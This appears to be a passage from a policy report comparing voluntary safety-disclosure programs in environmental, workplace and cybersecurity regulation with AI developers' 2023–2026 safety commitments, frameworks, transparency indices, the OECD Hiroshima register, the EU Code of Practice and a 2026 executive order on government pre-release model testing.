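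Stafford (2007), in *Consequences of Environmental Self-Policing*, also found that regulators inspected facilities less after they disclosed, but in that study facilities with poor records benefited more. If that is right, disclosure may have helped some bad performers avoid attention. Toffel and Short's evidence is stronger on this point because their data covered the life of the program up to 2003, while Stafford's covered two years of enforcement.

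Researchers also disagree about whether fear of inspectors leads companies to report their own violations. Toffel and Short cite earlier work, including their own, in which facilities under heavier scrutiny were more likely to disclose. Rechtschaffen describes similar findings from the United States and Canada, where inspections made paper mills more likely to report their own violations or emissions. But *Corporate self-policing and the environment*, which compared 551 companies that used the Audit Policy with 551 that did not, found no evidence that inspections and enforcement increased use of the policy. However, every company in the second group had been caught breaking an environmental law, which makes the comparison a poor way to detect the effect of scrutiny.

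### A liability shield for threat data

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields companies from lawsuits over sharing threat indicators, such as the internet address an attack came from or the digital fingerprint of a malicious file. A company under attack can help others by sharing these indicators, but its lawyers may worry that someone will sue over the privacy of the data. To be protected, the company must follow the Act's rules, which include removing irrelevant personal information. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency runs a free service, Automated Indicator Sharing, that passes indicators between the government and participants.

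The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security found that participation in the service and the amount of information shared rose at first, in 2019 and 2020, but that the information was "not always adequate to identify and mitigate cyber threats" (Inside Cybersecurity, *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system*). Participants the inspector general interviewed wanted information they could act on.

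The service then lost participants, falling from 304 to 135 between 2020 and 2022, while the number of indicators shared fell by 93 percent, according to SC Media's *Federal threat sharing system revival promised by CISA*. FedScoop's *CISA's outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says* reports that use of the service was at its lowest since 2017. The inspector general blamed the loss of participants mainly on CISA's poor efforts to recruit and keep them. Most of the drop in indicators happened because one federal agency stopped sharing over security concerns, so the 93 percent figure is weak evidence of how companies behaved.

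The Act protected companies throughout those two years, yet more than half of the participants left, so a liability shield was clearly not enough to keep them. The shield may still have helped, since even fewer companies might have shared without it, and companies can also share with each other outside the government's service. But it only removes a risk of sharing and doesn't give companies a reason to share. They can easily free ride, because a participant can receive everyone else's indicators without contributing any.

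The program is also a weak test of candour because indicators describe the attacker. A company can share thousands of them without revealing that its own defences were poor or that the attack succeeded. A frontier developer's safety information, by contrast, is mostly about its own product.

The government did not treat the arrangement as permanent either. The Act was due to lapse on 1 October 2025 (Friedman, 2025, *DHS inspector general raises concerns over CISA indicator sharing program*). Days earlier, the inspector general found that the agency had met the Act's requirements but had no final plan for running the service after the Act expired (DHS OIG, 2025, *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing*). A company deciding whether to build sharing into its systems had to consider that it might lose both the protection and the service.

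### Fewer inspections for safe workplaces

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has run its Voluntary Protection Programs since 1982. A workplace that joins gets public recognition as a model of safety and an exemption from routine OSHA inspections. Inspectors still come after a death, a serious injury or a worker's complaint.

Joining OSHA's program takes far more effort than joining the pollution programs did. A workplace must have had a full safety system for at least a year, have no recent wilful violations, and have injury and illness rates below its industry's average. Three to five OSHA staff spend about four days checking the site. Members then report their injury rates and assess their own hazards every year. OSHA returns to sites in the top tier, called Star, every three to five years.

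Injury rates at member sites look very good. Rechtschaffen reports that in 1992, when about 150 sites belonged, rates averaged 35 to 65 percent below what OSHA would have expected for similar industries. By 1996, membership had doubled in three years, and rates were 45 percent below the industry average. OSHA officials later put the difference at about 50 percent.

OSHA's voluntary safety program admits only workplaces with below-average injury rates, so its members would have low rates even if the program made nobody safer. OSHA had never compared members with similar workplaces outside the program, according to GAO's *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009). It had paid Gallup to study the program's effects, but only 34 percent of sites completed the questionnaire and nobody verified their answers.

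A smaller experiment in California provides better evidence. In the early 1980s the state's safety agency stopped routine inspections at some large construction sites and let joint committees of workers and managers police them, with advice from a state officer. The workers had the most to lose from a hidden hazard. Accident rates at those sites were significantly lower than at comparable projects, including others run by the same companies.

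GAO also had reason to doubt the national injury figures. It drew a random sample of 184 member sites and compared the rates they had reported with the rates OSHA staff noted on their visits. Data were missing for 43 percent of the sample, and the two rates differed at 35 percent of the sites with usable data. One site had reported a rate of zero when the true rate was 1.7 cases per 100 workers. GAO does not say how many of the errors made a site look safer than it was. In almost 80 percent of the cases GAO checked, OSHA's regional staff had not obtained the permission needed to see workers' medical records, so they could not verify the rates properly.

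Some employees told GAO that managers used the program's injury limits to pressure them not to report injuries. Such pressure is predictable when a reward depends on a low injury count, because a site that records every injury honestly risks losing its membership.

Members also faced few consequences for poor safety records. From January 2003 to August 2008, 32 workers died at 30 member sites. Five of those sites left voluntarily and OSHA put five on probation for a year, but it let 17 stay until their next scheduled review. Investigations at the other three were still open. One of the 17 had three separate fatal incidents. Another kept its Star status after inspectors found seven serious violations related to a death and one for discrepancies in its injury records. In 2007, 12 percent of members had at least one three-year average injury rate above their industry's, and one of them reported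 a rate of 10.0 against an industry average of 2.4.

OSHA was trying to expand the program at the time and gave its regional offices yearly targets for new members. Membership grew from 1,039 sites in 2003 to 2,174 in 2008, the year OSHA also relaxed the injury requirement. Staff under pressure to recruit members are probably reluctant to expel them. The annual self-assessments, which might have contained the most useful information, mostly stayed in the regional offices, and headquarters did not use them. In August 2009, OSHA's acting head ordered the regions to tighten their oversight in response to GAO's findings (Barab's *Improving Administration of the Voluntary Protection Programs*).

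### What the reward paid for

The pilots' waiver and the Audit Policy both reward specific admissions, so a pilot or company that leaves something out gets no protection for it. This is a large improvement on the incentive model's registry, which rewards every member and has to catch shirkers afterwards. In that registry, members do better by being honest than by shirking only if p(R + S) is at least c. OSHA's program did poorly on this condition because it seldom verified injury rates and rarely expelled anyone. A reward for admissions still needs some chance of detection, because people have no reason to seek protection if their violation will never be discovered.

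OSHA rewarded members for good results, and some of the results they reported were false. An AI registry would repeat this mistake if it gave lighter oversight to developers that reported few incidents or low scores on tests for dangerous capabilities. The registry would do better to protect developers for each incident they reported in full, but not for anything they left out.

It probably also matters that pilots report for themselves. A pilot who files a report protects his or her own licence and doesn't need the airline's permission, so NASA can learn about hazards the airline would rather keep quiet. A company's disclosure has to get past managers and lawyers, who weigh it against the company's other interests. But the pilots' program was the only one of these to rely on individual reports, and it also offered the most complete protection, so its success can't be credited to individual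 reporting alone. Individual reporting would also be awkward to copy in AI. An engineer at a frontier developer has no government licence to lose and is more likely to fear being fired or sued by the employer, which an agency's promise of leniency would not prevent.

The FAA could already ground pilots, and the EPA could already fine factories, before anyone offered pilots and factories relief from those penalties in return for disclosure. Such relief is no incentive where there is no penalty, as is the case for much of the safety information a registry would most want. California, New York and Illinois do not require developers to report most near misses, so a developer that keeps one to itself has broken no reporting rule and needs no immunity from a fine. The smaller frontier developers that California's penalty clause leaves out also need no such immunity, even for incidents they must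 report. Protection from private lawsuits, which several AI proposals offer, could still encourage developers to disclose, but only if they expect someone to sue. For everything else, a government would have to create a duty to report before it could offer relief from the punishment for breaking it.

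## Did AI companies keep the voluntary commitments of 2023 and 2024?

Pilots report their own mistakes partly because a report can save them from a suspension. The AI companies that made safety promises to governments in 2023 and 2024 had far less to gain. They got good publicity and some hope of delaying regulation, but no legal protection, contracts or lighter inspections. Their record shows how much developers disclose when they get little in return.

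### Eight promises to the White House

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight voluntary commitments with the Biden administration. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The companies promised to:

- have their own staff and outside experts probe models for dangers, a practice called red-teaming
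- share information about dangerous capabilities and evaded safeguards with governments and each other
- protect unreleased model weights from theft
- reward outsiders who report weaknesses
- help people recognise AI-generated audio and images
- publish reports on each model's capabilities, limits and safety tests
- research the risks that AI poses to society
- use AI to help with problems such as climate change and cancer

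The commitments are three pages long, and the White House did not say what would count as keeping them or set up a system for checking. The July version applied to models more powerful than GPT-4 and any other model released at the time, while the September version applied to models more powerful than the signing company's own best model. The companies intended to follow the commitments until regulations on the same subjects came into force.

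### What the companies could show

The most thorough check is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025). They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the White House text. Two of the researchers independently scored all 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024. The two agreed on about three quarters of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

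The average company met 53 percent of the indicators. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with four.

Companies did best on marking AI-generated content, averaging 92 percent, but half of them made no audio or image models and got most of their points automatically. The eight that made such models averaged 84 percent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 percent in the paper's abstract and 23 percent in its detailed results. The two averages differ because one gives Palantir zero and the other gives it full marks.

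The individual indicators are more useful for judging a registry:

| What the company had to show | Companies that did, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| It reports what its model can do | 16 |
| It states how people should not use the model | 15 |
| It shares non-public safety information with other companies | 9 |
| It belongs to a restricted forum that shares information on risks | 7 |
| It reports its safety evaluations | 5 |
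| It shares non-public safety information with a government | 2 |
| Its red-teaming covers every risk that the White House listed | 2 |

All 16 companies published their models' capabilities, which also helps to sell the models. Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI reported safety evaluations. Only OpenAI and Anthropic received credit for informing a government, and both had signed separate agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. The other 14 had made the same general promise to share information, but Wang and colleagues found no public evidence that they had shared any with a government.

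These scores measure disclosure better than compliance. A company that kept a promise without publishing anything about it scored zero on that promise, although only the commitment on public reporting required publication. Some secrecy is also sensible, since a detailed account of how a company protects its model weights could help someone steal them. Other scores were generous. Meta earned the point for protecting children because of its work with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse.

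Companies that signed in July averaged 69 percent, and those that signed in September averaged 45 percent. This resembles Climate Challenge, where utilities that joined late cut their emissions no more than non-members did, but most of the gap here is between six large developers and everyone else. Those six, all July signers, belong to an industry association called the Frontier Model Forum and averaged 74 percent. Inflection, the seventh July signer, had lost most of its staff to Microsoft in March 2024 and scored 37 percent, below the September average. Several of the later signers did not build frontier models, so some of the promises hardly applied to them. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the first group's business better.

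### A framework by February 2025

Governments then made more specific requests. At Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. Politico reported in April 2024 that three of them had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute the agreed access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

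In May 2024 sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They included most of the leading American developers as well as companies from Canada, China, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris, so anyone could check whether a company had met the deadline. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) gives that deadline as 10 February 2025.

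AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) sets out what the frameworks had to contain. Each company would define thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable and explain how it would stay below them. If it could not, it would "in the extreme" neither develop nor deploy the model. Companies would also report publicly on their implementation, unless doing so would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. They would share the more sensitive details with trusted parties such as their home governments, "as appropriate". Companies could change their approach if they publicly explained why.

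The evaluation group METR noted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) that three signers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, already had detailed frameworks. Around the deadline, Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and xAI published theirs, bringing the number of original signers with a published framework to ten. xAI published only a draft, and took six months to finish it after saying it would take three.

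A later edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with frameworks, including two, Magic and Nvidia, that were not among the original sixteen. It lists no framework from IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute or Zhipu. Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) still had no published framework in mid-2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

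Signers had also promised to do more than publish a document. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, checked the frameworks against the full Seoul text soon after the deadline and judged that most signers, including Meta and xAI, had fallen short on at least one part, according to the announcement in Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025).

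The frameworks also scored poorly against the standards of older industries. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) graded all twelve on 65 criteria based on risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 51 percent, so companies could have made up much of the shortfall by adopting practices already in each other's frameworks.

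Vague wording caused many of the low scores. Companies said that they "may consider" pausing, or would act "as appropriate", and they described intolerable risk with unmeasurable words like "severe". Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks are more useful to the companies themselves than to outsiders trying to hold them to account. The scores cover only what companies wrote down, so they can understate or overstate how careful a company is in practice. Stelling and colleagues also acknowledge that they set a high bar for a young industry.

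### Models that arrived before their safety reports

Companies publish frameworks that describe what they intend to do and reports that describe what they found about particular models. In 2025, several of these reports came late.

| Model | Public release | Safety report |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April |
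| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August |

Google's explanation was that the March release of Gemini 2.5 Pro was experimental, although the public could already use it. Google first published a short report, then a fuller one later. That August, sixty British politicians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments.

OpenAI said GPT-4.1 needed no separate report because it was not a frontier model. The Seoul commitments support that defence, since they cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. But if developers decide which models count, they can choose when the commitments apply. A registry would need a definition of covered models that doesn't depend on the developer's opinion, such as a threshold of computing power or a score on a common test.

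These delays may have had innocent causes, since rivals were releasing models every few weeks and a report takes time to write. But in the first weeks after a release, outsiders could not tell whether a report was late because the results were bad or because it wasn't finished. In Dye's model, this uncertainty helps a company with bad news. California's disclosure law now covers this part of the promise, so keeping it is no longer voluntary there.

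### Two report cards

Two scorecards have tracked the companies over several years. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the latest edition of one of them, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about training data, computing power, the model itself and its use. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025.

The rise came largely because the researchers asked companies to submit their own reports in 2024. Each company that the index had also scored in 2023 disclosed something new. But favorable publicity evidently did not keep companies interested for long. In 2025 only 30 percent of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74 percent, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Anthropic and Mistral both wrote their own reports in 2024 but left the researchers to prepare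 them in 2025.

The fall from 58 to 41 exaggerates the change because the researchers replaced many indicators in 2025, raised the standard for others and scored some companies for the first time. Of the nine companies scored in both years, seven scored lower in 2025. Mistral fell by 37 points, Meta by 29 and OpenAI by 14, while Amazon, Google and Anthropic each lost six or fewer. Harder questions could account for the small drops, but companies also stopped disclosing some information. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

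Much of this index has little to do with catastrophic risk. IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's history, yet it signed the Seoul commitments and is missing from METR's list of frameworks. The index also counts only public information, so sharing information privately would not raise a developer's score. The Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) notes that developers increasingly do this.

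The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stronger action on AI risks, grades companies more directly on safety. For its July 2026 index, seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using public evidence and a survey that five of the companies completed. The table also shows whether each company signed the Seoul commitments.

| Company | Signed at Seoul | Published framework | Information sharing | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 |
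|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | B+ | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | B− | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | B− | C | C |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | D+ | D | D+ |
| Z.ai | Yes | No | D | D | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | D | D− | D− |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | No | No | D− | D | F |
| Mistral | Yes | No | D− | Not graded | F |

Signing the Seoul commitments is a weak sign of how open a company is. Mistral signed them and got the same grade for information sharing as DeepSeek, which did not sign. Publishing a framework does not guarantee openness either. In December, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) credited xAI with meaningful steps towards a structured framework, but seven months later the company got a failing grade overall and did not return the survey.

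The grades rely heavily on judgement. Reviewers could weight the evidence in each area as they liked, and the institute says it cannot verify companies' claims or easily separate poor disclosure from poor practice. The July edition added indicators on military use and major safety incidents, so an overall grade could fall without any change in disclosure. Even the information-sharing grade partly depends on a company's politics, since one indicator is whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that several panel members are prominent advocates with strong concerns about advanced AI. Mistral complained to Axios that the index penalises companies that release their models' weights, because customers of such companies can add their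 own safety controls.

### Anthropic stops promising to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, tied each level of dangerous capability to a set of safeguards. Anthropic promised to pause developing and deploying a model if it reached a level before the safeguards were ready. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped that promise in a new version of the policy.

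Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for changing its safety policy. Its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Models passed the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the slower laboratory studies did not clearly show that it was high. Governments had done less than the company hoped. A company acting alone might also be unable to put some of the old policy's strongest safeguards in place. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

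The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Its own commitments are modest and mainly keep existing protections. Anthropic moved the protection of model weights against theft by governments to the industry recommendations. In exchange, it promised a public list of safety goals, which it does not treat as binding, and a Risk Report every three to six months. These reports assess the overall danger from its models, including some it uses only internally.

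Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its promise, and that some of them concluded that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. But the promise had never been absolute. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point to a footnote that let Anthropic lower its safeguards in an extreme emergency caused by a reckless rival. The second version of the policy widened the exception to cover any competitor about to pass a threshold without equivalent protections. Many people nevertheless believed the promise was binding, and Anthropic did not correct them.

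Williams and Freund first disliked the change but came to see it more favourably, mainly because the published goals and Risk Reports make the company more open. They say that whether the new policy does good overall depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how its rivals react. They still think that dropping the promise makes it more likely that an unacceptably dangerous model will be released, although they already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. A pause would have shown the world that the company took a danger seriously, whereas a report in which Anthropic calls the risk unacceptable and then defends the release will get less attention. They also object that Anthropic still sets its own goals, grades its own progress and chooses what to redact. The policy requires an outside review of a Risk Report only when a model is extremely capable and the company has cut a significant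 amount from the public version.

The change matters for disclosure because a promise to pause discourages a company from reporting danger. Under the old policy, a company that declared that its model had crossed a threshold might have had to delay a product worth billions, so it had a reason to find the evidence inconclusive. Anthropic gave this incentive as another reason for the change. In the incentive model, the promise raised c, the cost of honest reporting, for a developer with something alarming to report. Dropping the promise lowers c, so Anthropic may report more frankly even as its safeguards become less certain. A registry that required members to stop work whenever they reported a danger would have the same problem. The registry could reduce the problem by using tests that the developer does not run itself to decide when work must stop.

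### Promises that depend on rivals

Other developers had put similar conditions in their frameworks before Anthropic's change. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would announce the adjustment publicly. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others across the field adopted similar ones. Under its own framework, Meta considered whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so a danger that already existed elsewhere might not count.

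Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute concluded that all four companies had weakened or abandoned earlier promises to pause. Anthropic, OpenAI and the chief executive of Google DeepMind have since said that they support having the option of a pause, but only if leading developers in several countries stop together under terms that everyone can verify.

Conditions like these have a reasonable justification. If a careful developer stops alone, a careless one may take the lead, and the world may be no safer. A company is also more likely to keep a promise that does not require it to sacrifice its business for no gain in safety.

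But such promises can all fail at once. Suppose three developers each promise to hold back a dangerous model unless a rival releases a similar one without safeguards. Even if all three keep that promise for years, they are free to release their own models once a fourth company that promised nothing does so. Such a company is plausible, since four of the nine companies in the institute's index had no published framework by mid-2026. The conditions also make it harder to tell when a company has broken its promise, because outsiders would have to judge the rival's model and safeguards as well as the company's own.

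### Did signing change anything?

The companies may have committed to what they already planned to do. OpenAI had hired outside experts to test GPT-4 and published their findings in March 2023, four months before the White House commitments. The UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* records that six companies published outlines of their safety policies for Britain's summit that November, so the request at Seoul was not new to them. The high scores for reporting capabilities also fit this explanation, because companies would have announced those anyway. The White House study cannot test the explanation, because nobody had scored the companies on the same indicators before they signed.

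The publication dates are the best evidence that the Seoul summit had an effect. Three signers had detailed frameworks at the time of the summit, and ten had at least a draft nine months later. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published in the first ten days of February 2025, much as researchers rushed to register clinical trials before the journal editors' deadline. Four competitors are unlikely to have finished at the same time by chance. Some would probably have published eventually, but the deadline set in Seoul seems to have made them publish sooner.

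Anthropic argues that voluntary policies also changed what companies did. It says its own policy led it to build filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and it switched these on in May 2025. It also says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version. The filters are a real change in practice, though the claim that the policy caused them comes from Anthropic. Anthropic also wrote the policy before the Seoul commitments, so the filters are better evidence for the value of a company's detailed rules than for the value of a general promise to governments.

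The commitments therefore probably led companies to publish more frameworks, and sooner. There is much less evidence that they got companies to disclose information they would rather have kept private. Only five of the 16 White House signers had publicly reported safety evaluations by the end of 2024, and in 2025 even leading developers released models before the accompanying reports. Companies also weakened their promises to stop work as their models approached the thresholds that would have triggered them.

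The frameworks may have had more influence as models for legislation. California, New York and the European Union drew on them when writing their disclosure rules. California's fines for breaking a published framework give a cautious company a reason to promise less, but so far the frameworks have become fuller. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all expanded theirs as American and European legal deadlines approached. That timing makes it hard to credit the later improvements to the promises made at Seoul.

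## What have the voluntary schemes of 2025 and 2026 obtained from AI developers?

Under the promises of 2023 and 2024, companies decided what to report and gained little except good publicity. Governments have since tried four other arrangements. The G7 countries set up a public register, and the European Union wrote a code that makes it simpler to comply with a binding law. The Trump administration asked developers for early access to their most capable models, and later for promises about auditing and internal controls.

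### Sixty reports that nobody checks

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) launched the *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* in February 2025. It is the nearest thing to a public voluntary registry of AI safety information. Organisations use it to report on how they follow the code of conduct for developers of advanced AI that the G7 adopted in 2023 under the name Hiroshima AI Process. The OECD published the first batch of reports in spring 2025.

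The reward for filing is recognition, because organisations can show customers and officials that they took part, and there is no penalty for not filing. The OECD warns that taking part is not an endorsement of an organisation's practices or a certification that it complies with the code.

By late November 2026 the OECD had published 60 reports from 44 organisations, 25 in 2025 and 35 in 2026. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI filed in both years, and Google appears to have as well. Amazon filed once, in October 2025. Meta, xAI, Nvidia and Mistral have never filed. Most of the other participants are far from the frontier of AI development. They include a preparatory school in South Korea, which has filed twice, the Paris transport operator RATP and several small consultancies.

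Sixteen of the 25 organisations that filed in 2025 filed again in 2026. When the OECD launched a second version of its reporting form in May 2026, it listed 55 organisations that had promised to use it (OECD, 2026). Only 20 of them had done so by late November, and Amazon and Mistral were among those that had not. Anthropic filed although it was not on the list. The OECD had encouraged organisations to file by 1 September, but those that filed late were only left out of the next analytical review. This is a far milder consequence than medical journals' refusal to publish unregistered trials.

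The reports' contents are a bigger problem than the turnout. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) examines the first 24 reports, which ran from 9 to 60 pages. The original form had 39 questions on subjects such as risk testing, security and incident handling. The answers were hard to compare because companies could write at any length, and some described particular models while others described company-wide policies. Most answers were general. Companies described their testing programs but rarely gave results such as error rates, and many did not distinguish current practices from plans.

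OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is typical of the larger developers' filings and adds little to the safety documents the company had already published. To explain how it tests models, OpenAI wrote that more than 100 outside testers had probed GPT-4o before its launch, and linked to the earlier document in which it had reported this. Asked whether it uses incident reports, including other organisations' reports, to identify risks, the company answered only "yes".

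The form is partly at fault. Bogen and colleagues point out that many of its questions asked whether an organisation did something, without asking for details. They also found that companies under intense public scrutiny could give less detail than others, because they could link to the many documents they had already published.

The OECD publishes every report to its register in full, without reviewing or verifying it, and tells organisations not to include confidential, proprietary or otherwise sensitive information. A developer that has found a dangerous capability and not announced it would therefore have good reason to leave it out. The register can collect descriptions of how companies manage risk, but it is poorly suited to collecting their most serious findings.

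The second version of the form addresses some of these complaints. It is simpler and more structured, and it has different questions for companies that develop models, build applications or only use AI. It is mainly meant to attract more participants, especially small and medium-sized businesses, and 19 organisations have filed their first reports since it appeared. The OECD still does not check the reports.

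Supporters value the register for other reasons. OECD (2025) concluded from the first reports that leading developers were taking significant steps to make their systems more robust and secure, though it relied only on the companies' own descriptions. Some participants told researchers that filling in the form had helped them clarify who was responsible for what and find gaps in their policies. This benefit comes from writing the report, so the public would get it even if nobody read the report.

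A better defence is that voluntary reporting can be a first step towards common standards. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) call the Hiroshima framework voluntary, self-attested and unverified, but they compare it to early climate reporting. Companies first disclosed climate risks in whatever form they liked, then adopted a common framework, and regulators later built mandatory standards on it. The emissions of British listed companies did fall by about 8 percent compared with those of similar European firms, but this was after Britain required them to disclose their emissions each year.

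Saeri and colleagues also show which risks companies discuss when nobody tells them what to cover. They searched public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies. Among those that develop general-purpose AI, 85 percent acknowledged the risk of discrimination and only 15 percent the risk of misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. The sample left out several leading developers because they were not listed on a stock exchange. Still, the gap supports the researchers' recommendation that a reporting form name the risks every company must address.

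### A simpler way to obey the law

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but the AI Act binds developers whether or not they sign the code. Independent experts drafted the code for the European Commission, which published it in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency and copyright for all general-purpose models, and one on safety and security for models that pose systemic risk.

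A company that signs the code can use it to show that it complies. The Commission promised signers less paperwork and more legal certainty, and said it would focus on whether they were following the code. It can also take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. For the first year, it agreed to treat signers as acting in good faith even if they had not yet put every measure in place. A company that does not sign must show compliance another way, for example by comparing its own measures with those in the code. The Commission has told such companies to expect more requests for information and for access to their models.

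This changes the calculation in the incentive model. A developer that stays out of an ordinary registry saves c, the cost of honest reporting. Under the AI Act, it bears most of that cost whether or not it signs the code, so c has little effect on its decision and a modest reward can be enough to get it to sign. A company then has reason to refuse only if it thinks the code demands more than the law does, or if it expects weak enforcement against companies that don't sign.

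In July 2025 Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the company would not sign the code of practice for the EU's AI Act, saying that it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. He noted that dozens of European companies had asked for a delay to the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which is the one that matters to a government interested in dangerous capabilities. The company complained that other parts of the code would harm innovation and that the copyright provisions overreached. It still has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright.

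The Commission's first list of signers in August 2025 had about two dozen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but no Chinese developers.

Signers of the safety chapter disclose far more than participants in the Hiroshima register, but to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. They give the office their safety framework and a report on each model that poses systemic risk, with test results and the company's reasons for considering the risk acceptable. They also report serious incidents, within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. Theft of model weights counts as a serious breach even if nobody is hurt, a case the three American state laws don't cover.

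The public receives much less. Signers publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive details. Mistral, for example, had published no safety framework by mid-2026. If any of its models poses systemic risk, it should have given one to the AI Office, but outsiders cannot tell whether it did.

The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test models itself and impose fines, and the year of leniency for signers is over. Models that were already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Meta, which did not sign the code, faces the same fines as other developers but cannot cite adherence to the code as evidence of compliance. Enforcement also makes empty filings riskier for signers, a deterrent that the voluntary pollution programs lacked.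 Because the filings are confidential, outsiders cannot easily judge how much more the AI Office has learned since August.

### Thirty days with the model

A report can leave things out, but a government that can use the model can look for them itself. That is the idea behind Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives federal agencies 60 days to set up the following process:

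1. The agencies develop classified tests of how capable AI models are in cybersecurity, which includes breaking into computer systems.
2. The director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still developing meets that definition.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The government has to protect the developer's secrets.
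5. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners that get early access, with the aim of strengthening the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30-day period comes before the release to partners, which may be well before the public release. The government does not approve or block models at any step in the process, and the order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing. It has no provision on publishing test results. The tests cover only cyber capabilities, so a model would not qualify on the basis that it could help someone make a biological weapon.

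Developers had some success in keeping the process short. An earlier draft allowed the government up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The think tank CSIS judged the result timid in *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*.

Some developers had been giving governments early access for two years. OpenAI signed voluntary agreements with the American and British AI safety institutes in August 2024, according to its filing to the Hiroshima register, and Anthropic made a similar agreement with the American institute. In 2025 OpenAI announced that government testers had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. An attacker could have combined them to take over a user's session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

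That episode is some of the best evidence for favoring testing access over written reports, because even an honest report from OpenAI could not have mentioned flaws that the company had not found. OpenAI also benefited from the testing, which may explain why it took part without legal protection or payment.

### How voluntary is the order?

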